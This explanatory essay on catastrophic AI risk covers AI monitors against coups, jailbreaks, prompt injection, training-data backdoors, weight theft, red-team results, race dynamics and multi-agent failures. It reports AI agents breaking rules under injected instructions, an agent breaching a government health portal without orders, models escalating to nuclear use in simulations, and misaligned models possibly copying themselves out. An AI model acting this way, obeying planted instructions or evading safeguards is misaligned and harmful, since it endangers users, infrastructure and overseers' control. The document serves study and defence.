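These arguments are stronger against an AI that exposes its users than against one that declines an order. A model would need little context to refuse to fire on a parliament, and refusing gives it no new power. Armies already train soldiers to disobey clearly illegal orders without expecting them to judge everything their government does. Barak may well be right in predicting that governments will ask for more obedient models, but legislatures could decide otherwise.

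Barak would rather use AI to watch the people in power. An AI monitor's memory can be erased after each inspection, so a government could show it far more secret material than it would show a human inspector. Officials could not hide evidence from the monitor among thousands of documents. The monitor could also follow clear rules about what to report, set through a democratic process instead of by an AI company. For this to work, courts, legislatures and the press would need access to AI about as good as the executive's.

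Oversight has to be in place before an attempt, because whoever wins a coup can switch the monitors off. Oversight also depends on honest monitors. If one company supplies both the army's AI and the AI that inspects it, the same hidden loyalty could compromise both. Davidson and colleagues propose auditing systems for hidden loyalties and buying AI for critical uses from several independent companies. Auditors could practise on test models with planted loyalties to at least measure how often they miss one.

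## What happens when attackers target the AI systems themselves?

Safeguards and AI monitors protect people only if attackers can't get round them. In published tests, skilled attackers have usually defeated AI systems' defences, although the best-defended models now take far more effort to break than models did a few years ago. Testers can safely try these attacks before criminals do, so developers have more chances to learn from them than anyone has with biological weapons or coups.

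### What the attacker controls

In the simplest kind of attack, the attacker controls only the AI system's input. For example, small changes to a photograph can make image-recognition software mistake one object for another, even though the photograph still looks normal to a person.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to get past the model's refusals. Business Standard's *Explained* notes that a jailbroken chatbot may only write harmful text, while one with access to other systems can do more damage. It also describes a first attempt by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, to rate how severe a jailbreak is.

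Prompt injection means hiding instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The attacker doesn't need an account on the system, and the victim is usually the agent's user. In the earlier example, the planted message that made a grid operator's agent shut down power stations would be a prompt injection.

An attacker can also act before a model is trained, by adding harmful examples to its training data, much of which comes from the public web. This is called data poisoning. It can leave a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. A backdoor planted this way is similar to a hidden loyalty, except that it comes from an outsider.

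Finally, attackers can steal a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model without the developer's knowledge.

### How an attack could become a catastrophe

Most of these attacks would do limited damage today, because people can usually switch off an AI agent and do its work themselves. The danger grows as AI takes over systems that people no longer know how to run by hand. Suppose a country relies on AI to detect incoming drones, and an enemy discovers a flight pattern that the AI fails to detect. The enemy would gain more by keeping the pattern secret until the first hour of a war than by using it on a single drone.

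An attack would do more damage if many agents shared one model. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI agents to order drugs, and a malicious message has a 1% chance of fooling each agent. If the agents fail independently, the message fools about ten of them, and the other hospitals can help. If they all run the same model and react in the same way, the message has a 1% chance of fooling all 1,000 and otherwise fools none. The attacker can improve those odds by testing messages on its own copy of the agent and sending only one that works.

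A backdoor could have the same effect everywhere the poisoned model is used. Jailbreaks and model theft are dangerous mainly because they remove safeguards against misuse, such as biological attacks.

### Go programs that lost to weak players

The board game Go provides the clearest example of how hard these weaknesses are to remove. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. The first won by getting KataGo to end the game too early, but it worked only when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

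The researchers then gave KataGo a rule that prevented this trick. When they repeated their search, they found a different attack, which led KataGo to build a ring of stones and fail to recognize that the ring was about to be captured. This attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level, and training it took less than 14% as much compute as training KataGo. Amateurs could beat the attacking programs. Human experts learned the ring attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

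KataGo's developer responded by training the program on examples of the ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that the improved KataGo never lost to the original attack. They then retrained the attacker against it, with 8% of the computing power used for the defence, and the retrained attacker won 92% of games with only a slight variation on the original attack. Even when KataGo looked much further ahead before each move, the best such attack won 56% of games.

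Tseng and colleagues also tried to exhaust the possible attacks by running nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving. By the end, the defender almost always beat the attackers from earlier rounds. But a new attacker still beat the defender in 81% of games, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power. This attacker did worse when the defender looked further ahead.

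KataGo's developer had patched an attack without removing the weakness behind it. In ordinary software, a programmer can often find and correct the faulty line of code, which stops every attack that depends on it. Nobody can point to an equivalent line in KataGo. It learned to handle particular rings from more examples, whereas Tseng and colleagues say that people can easily explain the general danger to a novice.

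Go should have been an easy case for defenders. KataGo is far better than any human, its opponent has a limited number of legal moves, and it trained against an opponent that was trying to win. But the attackers could practise without limit against an unchanging copy of KataGo, whereas a company that noticed such practice might stop it. These experiments also don't measure how well today's language models resist attack.

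### The same problem in language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, defeated most of them more than 90% of the time. Against one defence, the attack success rate rose from the reported 2% to 96%. The most resistant of the four filters they tested still failed 71% of the time.

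Unlike the old attacks, the new ones adapted to the defences. Developers had mostly tested their defences on a fixed list of old attacks, which shows little about how well they would stop a real attacker, who will try something else if the first attempt fails. Secrecy didn't help much. One defence depended on attackers not knowing how it worked, but attacks still succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge, compared with 95% with it.

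More than 500 people also tried to break some of these defences in an online contest. In a selected set of cases, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while in every case at least one person succeeded. A developer that tests only with automated attacks could miss attacks that people would find.

Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, and examined whether each defence could fail, not how many resources an attack would need. They tested most defences one at a time, whereas large AI companies combine several. They doubt that adding more filters would solve the problem, but consider filters useful against less determined attackers.

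*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by the security company Gray Swan AI and AISI, describes a much larger contest held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents running on 22 leading models. The agents had simulated jobs, such as handling medical records, and rules to follow. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and got agents to break their rules more than 62,000 times. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of rule. Instructions hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct requests from the user.

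The prizes came to $171,800, or less than $3 for each of the roughly 62,000 successful attacks made in a month. Few other fields can study so many failures so cheaply. The tests were fairly realistic, because the models were real and only their surroundings were simulated.

The contest also showed that attacks that defeated the most resistant models often worked on others, especially models from the same company. A government that buys AI from several companies, as Davidson and colleagues recommend to guard against coups, may therefore get less protection from prompt injection than it expects. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted the contest's attacks.

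### How much effort it takes to defeat safeguards

Effort spent on security makes AI systems harder to attack, but greater capability alone does little to help. AISI's red team, whose testers play the part of attackers, has found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested up to October 2025. A universal jailbreak works on many different harmful requests, so an attacker can reuse it. The time the team needs to find one has varied enormously. More recently, the team took about six hours to get past the hacking safeguards of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

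*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, measures an attacker's effort in money instead. FAR.AI ran the same automated search against four leading models and calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area.

| System | Type of harmful help | Effort needed to find a universal jailbreak, unless noted |
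|---|---|---|
| A leading system tested by AISI, 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes of an expert's time |
| Another leading system, released six months later | Biological | More than 7 hours of an expert's time |
| OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, May 2026 | Hacking | About 6 hours to get past the safeguards |
| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | Chemical, biological, hacking and others | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, July 2026 | The same | Less than $300 |
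| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | The same | None found; estimated at more than $14,000 |

These figures are hard to compare. The first two systems may come from different companies, and nobody has published a way to convert expert hours into FAR.AI's dollar figures. But they do show that a company can make its model much harder to jailbreak. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that jailbreaking a single model took about five hours for biological requests but only about ten minutes for other harmful ones. Davies attributes the improvements to effort and investment. If safeguards against hacking requests were among the weaker ones in 2025, six hours in 2026 would be a large improvement, but nobody has published tests of the same kind from both years to confirm it.

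OpenAI also reports progress against prompt injection. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test with 1,810 attacks collected by Gray Swan. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed against Astra about 45% of the time. The attacks came from contests held before Astra's release, so nobody had adapted them to Astra. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that adapted attacks would succeed more often.

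Attackers can also choose which model to attack. Someone who fails with Claude Fable 5 can try Grok 4.5, so strong safeguards on one model give limited protection while a model that is easier to attack offers similar help. According to FAR.AI, other developers already defend against every type of weakness it found. The feedback loop is therefore failing at its last step, applying known fixes, as it does when hospitals leave known software flaws unpatched.

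Strong safeguards on the most capable models can still give defenders a head start, which the UK AI Security Institute calls an "adaptation buffer".

### What a red team's result means

The time a red team takes to succeed gives an upper estimate of an attacker's costs. If an expert found a jailbreak in seven hours, another person with the same skills and access should need no more than about that long. At $200 an hour, that would cost $1,400, which a group as rich as Aum Shinrikyo could easily afford. A novice would need far longer to find a jailbreak, but could use somebody else's almost immediately, until the developer blocked it.

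Unlike a red team, the attacker also risks getting caught, so having to send suspicious requests for seven hours may protect people better than the price suggests. But an attacker who practises on a downloaded model first would need fewer attempts on the company's service, because attacks often work on more than one model.

A red team's failure to break a defense is harder to interpret. Nasr and colleagues write that such a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". FAR.AI's figure of more than $14,000 applies to its own search method and does not rule out an expert with a better idea finding a jailbreak for $100. For some models, FAR.AI found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks when it assumed an attacker with real expertise.

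The rule of three doesn't solve this problem, because an attacker will look for a method unlike those in past attempts and needs to succeed only once.

Developers can learn more by testing separately whether earlier patches still stop old attacks and whether a fresh search finds new ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company did both before releasing Astra. OpenAI also trained Astra against some automated attackers and reserved others for testing. Astra resisted the unfamiliar attackers better than earlier models had, which is some evidence that the training reduced a general weakness rather than only blocking known attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But all of these attackers came from OpenAI, and outsiders may think of attacks that its tools would miss.

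A useful measure of progress is how much harder it becomes to find a new attack after each round of repairs. If old attacks stop working but new ones are as easy to find as before, the developer is only patching individual attacks. If each new attack takes several times more effort to find than the last, the underlying weakness is probably shrinking. By this measure, there has been real progress on the best-defended models since 2024, but far from enough to stop a state or a wealthy group.

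### Backdoors that testing can miss

This kind of repeated testing works much less well against backdoors, because a backdoor does nothing until someone uses the trigger. If the attacker chose a random string of ten letters as the trigger, there would be about 140 trillion possibilities. A tester who tried a million every second would need more than four years to try them all.

Planting a backdoor may also be easier than researchers used to think. They had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, so larger models, which train on more data, would be harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger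 phrase and behave normally otherwise.

About 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work on every size of model, but 100 were too few. For the largest models, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data. If success had depended on the share of poisoned data, an attacker would have needed more than 5,000 documents to affect the largest model as much as 250 affected the smallest. The number of documents also mattered more than their share when the researchers tried to make a model switch from English to German, and when they poisoned a later stage of training so that a trigger made a model comply with harmful requests.

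Making a model produce gibberish only creates a nuisance. It is much harder to say how many documents it would take to make a model sabotage a power grid while passing every other test, or whether the pattern holds for today's largest models, which have far more than 13 billion parameters. Developers also filter their training data and continue training afterwards. Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it.

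Researchers can practise on backdoors they plant themselves, as auditors could with hidden loyalties. But an attacker can use a kind of backdoor that the researchers did not plant, and there may be no small failures outside the laboratory to reveal what they missed.

### Stolen weights

Theft of a model could make jailbreak defences irrelevant, because a company's safeguards mostly protect the copies it runs. A thief can switch off the filters and monitors, and cheaply train away the model's tendency to refuse. AISI describes the same problem with open-weight models, which are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, according to Davies's talk. The developer cannot repair a stolen copy or take it back. The thief can also study it in private to find attacks on the copies customers still use.

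Weights can spread quickly once they leave a company's control. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights publicly online. That model was too weak to help a weapon-maker much, but leaking a model that could replace a world-leading biologist would be far more serious.

The most capable models need expensive hardware, which would keep many criminals from running a stolen one at scale but would not stop a large state or a thief who rented computers under a false name. The thief might also publish the weights, and the cost of running a model of a given ability tends to fall over time.

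OpenAI strengthened its protection against theft in 2026. OpenAI says it encrypted saved copies of Astra and restricted who could access them after the Hugging Face incident, and once it judged that the model might reach its Critical level for hacking. These measures also make it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself out of the company.

A company can test its defenses against theft by hiring people to try to steal a decoy file. This would expose ordinary mistakes, such as giving an employee more access than the job requires. It is a weaker test of defenses against a state intelligence service, which may have methods that no hired team knows or may have recruited an employee. Because copying a model's file leaves the original in place, a company that doesn't detect the copying may learn of the theft only when someone uses the model.

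## Why would rivals take risks that none of them wants?

Guarding a model against theft and testing its safeguards take time, so a company that does this work may lose to a rival that skips it. Rivals may then do less of it to keep up with one another, even if all of them would prefer a slower and safer race, because a company that held back alone might only give the lead to a less careful one.

### How a race pushes safety down

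*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the problem with a simple model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's s is also the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

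A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by D = 0.2, and e is 0.5. If both were fully safe, the leader would win and there would be no disaster. But the follower could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, and it would prefer that to losing. The leader could then retake first place by cutting its own safety to just under 1, the follower could respond with another small cut, and so on.

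The follower gives up when the leader's safety has fallen to 0.4. To win from there, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, which would make winning worth about 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.4, which is also 0.2. By then the chance of disaster is 60%, and racing has lowered the leader's expected value from 1 to 0.4 and the follower's from 0.5 to 0.2.

In general, the follower gets s − D if it undercuts the leader and (1 − e)s if it doesn't. These are equal when

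s = D/e

which is the safety level the leader chooses whenever D is less than e. If e were 1 in the example, s would be 0.2 and the chance of disaster 80%. A leader that is ahead by e or more can afford to be fully safe. The formula also gives the best stable outcome, because a follower that had already cut its safety below 0.2 in the first example would force the leader below 0.4.

### More rivals and more information

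In the model, capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, then for each unit of safety it gives up, a team gains se/µ from a better chance of winning and loses 1/n, its chance of winning anyway against n − 1 equal rivals. Setting these equal gives a safety level of s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. More rivals therefore mean less safety, because each team has less to lose by cutting corners.

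With µ = 2, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

Knowing more makes the race more dangerous because a leader that can see a rival close behind knows it has to cut safety to stay ahead. Adding teams makes a close rival more likely. With µ = 2, the average gap between the top two teams falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. But extra teams can reduce the risk if µ is high and teams know only their own capability, because only weak teams then cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

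Information has a different effect in a newer model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back. This is probably because firms in a long race can each slow down on condition that the other does, which requires them to see each other's progress. The teams in the 2013 model choose once and cannot make or check a promise.

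### Would a warning help?

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* already know the exact chance of disaster, so a warning shot that only revealed the danger would change nothing. It would help a great deal if teams learned from it how to take precautions with less loss of speed. If precautions slowed teams half as much, the leader in the first example could choose a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%.

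Real developers disagree about how dangerous the race is, so a warning could also change their minds. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low but not if it is high. However, a frightening incident can make winning the race look more valuable. An AI that breaks into a well-defended company will alarm people who worry about losing control, but it may make a defence ministry want a similar system.

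In the 2013 model, only the winner can cause a disaster. This is too optimistic, because in reality a careless team in third place might cause one first. But the model is too pessimistic if coming second is still worth a lot, as it usually is in business, because companies would then have less reason to gamble.

### When the rivals are states

Enmity is probably highest between hostile states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Unlike the teams in the model, states can also attack a rival that is ahead.

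In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme before China could produce a bomb. A state that expected AI to give a rival lasting military dominance would have a similar reason to strike early, and the rival, expecting this, would have a reason to strike first.

AI could also weaken the threat of retaliation that discourages nuclear attacks. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines, and an enemy has a 50% chance of locating each one, independently of the rest. The enemy would find all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. If better AI raised the chance for each submarine to 90%, the enemy would find all ten about 35% of the time. The country might then decide to launch its missiles at the first sign of an attack, before it lost them.

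That would leave little time to check whether a sign of attack was real. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. Governments that dropped such human checks to save time would lose this protection against false alarms.

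### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied how AI models reason in such a crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose what they would actually do, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes the simulation replaced a choice with a more extreme one, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident.

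At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. After one side took a nuclear action, which could be as mild as putting its forces on alert, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times but chose it only once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step and the accident rule escalated it to all-out war.

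These rates are a poor guide to how often AI would escalate a real crisis. The rules gave territory to whichever side escalated more, and a side that gained enough territory won. The models' instructions also described one leader as a young president under pressure to look strong and the other as an unpredictable risk-taker. No humans played the same games for comparison, and all three models are now out of date. Payne also notes that nobody proposes letting such models make nuclear decisions.

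The change in GPT-5.2's behaviour is more informative. It used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17% of its games without a deadline, but in every game with one. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not fully explain the change. But officials who had tested the model only in unhurried crises would have thought it much more cautious than it was. In the one game where neither side used nuclear weapons, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns, so rivalry alone did not force the models to escalate.

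### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think the threat of attack could keep states from racing. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project by secretly corrupting a training run, launching a cyber attack or bombing a data centre. Its rivals would have good reason to do this, since the state might lose control of its AI or use it against them.

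Hendrycks and colleagues believe MAIM already describes the situation AI powers are in, though keeping it stable would take care. They suggest that states tell one another in advance how they would respond to a threatening project, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside. If MAIM worked, a team could no longer win by cutting corners, because the others would stop it when it pulled ahead.

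Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that MAIM would stay stable. If AI companies became good at stopping spies and hackers, missiles might be the only way left to carry out the threat. A state might then bomb a data centre, and risk nuclear war, because it wrongly believed that a dangerous model was being trained there. Deterrence also fails if one government doesn't believe the threat. And as algorithms and chips improve, developers may no longer need large data centres that a rival can find and hit, so MAIM could probably delay progress but not stop it for good.

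MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in when a state must act. A nuclear power promises to retaliate after an attack, and an attack is hard to miss. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival succeeds, so it must judge how close a secret project is to success, and it could easily act too early or too late.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence altogether, because it could buy time for safety research and negotiation. An unrestrained race might also lead to nuclear war, and they cannot say whether deterrence or such a race is more dangerous.

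### Is racing in anyone's interest?

People who want their country to race often see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this overstates the benefits of racing and understates its costs. They illustrate the change with rough pay-offs:

| What the two states do | Pay-offs assumed by supporters of racing | Revised pay-offs |
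|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

They lower the pay-off for winning because a narrow lead may not let a state dominate its rivals, who could steal its model or sabotage its data centres. They also lower the pay-off when both states race, because haste leaves less time for safety research and for slow processes such as passing laws. Solving alignment would deal with only one of the five catastrophic risks they list, which also include misuse and preventive war.

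But with the revised pay-offs, racing is still never the worse choice if the rival's decision is fixed. Both options earn 3 if the rival holds back, and racing earns 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. The argument therefore depends on another of the paper's claims, that a state which holds back makes its rival less likely to race. If the rival had a 60% chance of racing when the state raced, racing would be worth 1.8 on average, and holding back would be better only if it cut that chance below 40%. This threshold is only illustrative, as the paper warns against reading much into the exact numbers.

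It is unclear whether restraint would have that much influence. In 2025 the paper could argue that no race to AGI had begun, since governments were investing little in the most advanced AI and researchers still moved freely between countries. That argument is harder to defend now that Washington and Beijing are competing to dominate the next generation of AI, as VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

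### Seeing the danger but being unable to stop

People in other fields often fail to learn from a failure because nobody notices or understands it. Competitors in a race may do both and still be unable to fix the problem without falling too far behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much AI safety research is useful only to developers who can stop. A test that shows a model is too dangerous to release does little good if the company has to release it anyway.

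Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is for a company to commit to pausing on its own. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge, and it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The leader in the race model behaves the same way, taking full safety precautions only when its lead is large. Pausing alone might have helped a less careful company to win. But a promise that applies only to a company with a large lead gives no protection in a close race, which is when the model predicts the most danger.

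Rivals could avoid this problem by slowing down together. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinate the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

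Outside evaluators could make a later agreement easier to keep, although they would not slow anyone down by themselves. A company that can check whether its rivals are keeping a promise has less reason to break its own. But one large developer outside the agreement could give all the others a reason to leave it.

### The US-China dialogue

Rival states have sometimes learned from a near miss. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours to arrive. The two governments set up a direct line the following year. Both had seen how close they came to war, and the line didn't require either of them to give up any weapons.

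The United States and China are now trying something similar for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in late September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue, with the next meeting due by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. In Payne's simulation, a side that escalated by accident had no reliable way to tell its opponent that it was an accident. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers without orders, Washington could at least use the channel to say so, though Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe it.

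Many details were still missing that autumn. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in the other country. Australia has already said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government's health data portals, so such an incident could happen without more advanced AI.

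The channel would make misunderstandings less likely, but it would not make winning the race less attractive. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said America leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In the race model, the leader has the least room for safety when its lead is narrow like that. McGuire also thought the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

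In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two governments had launched the dialogue and were establishing the warning channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by Russian state media. He also expected them to share good methods for testing advanced models before release. Rivals may find this the easiest form of cooperation to accept, since better tests could make safety less burdensome for both without either giving up its position in the race.

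## Can many obedient AI systems produce a disaster that no one intended?

Some dangers appear only when many AI systems interact. Each system might do what its owner asks, yet together they might produce an outcome that no owner wants. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers still test AI systems in isolation, although groups of AI agents already trade million-dollar assets and recommend actions to military commanders.

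### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to work together. Two rescue drones might search the same valley because each predicts that the other will search the next one. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Two farmers' AI systems might each pump as much water as they can from a shared well until it runs dry. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete. Two airlines' pricing agents might each learn that the other responds to fare cuts with its own, and keep fares high although nobody told them to.

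Better alignment would do little to save the well, because each system already serves its farmer faithfully. The farmers need an agreement about the water, the drones need a rule for dividing up the search, and regulators need a way to notice that the airlines' agents have stopped competing.

Errors that hardly matter in one system can also add up. If an order for medicine passes through 50 AI agents and each independently makes a mistake 1% of the time, about 40% of orders will contain at least one mistake. Hammond and colleagues add that a group of agents might develop dangerous abilities that none of its members has alone.

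### The 2010 flash crash

Simple trading programs have already caused trouble that no one intended. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close.

Prices were already falling that day because of worries about Greek debt. At 2.32 pm, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value followed the S&P 500 share index. The firm had set it to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the firm's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings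 by only about 200.

The futures exchange then automatically paused trading for five seconds, and the price of the contracts began to recover. By then many firms had paused their own programs, which left almost no buyers for some shares. A few shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

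The selling program followed its instructions, but the British trader Navinder Sarao was tricking other traders on the day of the crash by placing orders that he meant to cancel. In 2016, he pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders. People still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

The stock market already had circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large fall, but the Dow had to fall 10% to trigger them. About five weeks after the crash, regulators approved a five-minute pause for any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. They later replaced this with limits on how far each share's price could move, and lowered the threshold for halting the whole market to a 7% fall. The market-wide halt stopped trading four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, and the market reopened each time. The limits on individual shares had worked less well on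 24 August 2015, when they caused nearly 1,300 pauses and made some funds harder to price.

The crash was easier to learn from than most failures because it happened at a known time, exchanges had records of every trade, and regulators could impose the same fix on everyone. Much of the damage was also reversible, but if military AI systems escalated a false alarm as quickly, nobody could undo the resulting missile strikes.

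### Critch's production web

Circuit breakers work because an exchange can stop all its traders at once. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that would continue no matter which people, companies or AI systems carried them out. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Persuading everyone to eat elsewhere can be easier than persuading one person to leave the group.

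Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, says that the structure of a market, such as whether it has monopolies, unions or effective regulators, explains such processes better than the choices of particular firms do.

In Critch's main story, technology companies sell AI software that helps managers run their businesses. Managers find that the software can direct staff without them. Companies that leave more decisions to people fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces even some chief executives.

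The most automated companies can negotiate faster with one another than with people. Companies in mining, construction, energy and robotic manufacturing begin to supply each other with everything they need, forming what Critch calls a production web. One company develops software that can do engineering work, including improving the management software. Within a few years, machines have replaced most of the human workers, who retire on generous terms.

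The companies sell people plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to convince a court that they are doing harm. They also switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, so regulators lose the records they need to follow what is happening. Even board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving humanity or just keeping it satisfied. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

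In one of Critch's variations on the story, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract more companies and grow faster, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. Both variations end as the original does because companies that automate more still beat those that automate less. Shutting down one company would only leave room for another. Critch therefore wants people to reduce the competitive pressure as well as build AI systems that care about human survival.

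Critch also argues that a false alarm could start a war whether AI systems retaliate automatically or people retaliate under orders, because in both cases each country is deterring the other with the threat of annihilation.

### Is this just ordinary misalignment?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that the companies in Critch's story are not really obedient. Shareholders want to stay alive, so an AI chief executive that served them would warn them of the danger and return their money when they asked. An automated company could invest as efficiently as its rivals and still let its owners decide how to spend the proceeds. Critch's description of the companies' true objectives as "large and opaque networks of parameters" gives this objection some support. If Christiano is right, solving the ordinary alignment problem would probably prevent the disaster.

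Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that owners might knowingly accept less of it. In his example, an AI chief executive at first checks its plans regularly with the board. The board finds that these meetings slow the company down and tells the AI to hold fewer. The AI may warn that it will serve the board less well, but the board tells it to cut the meetings anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none manages to arrange it.

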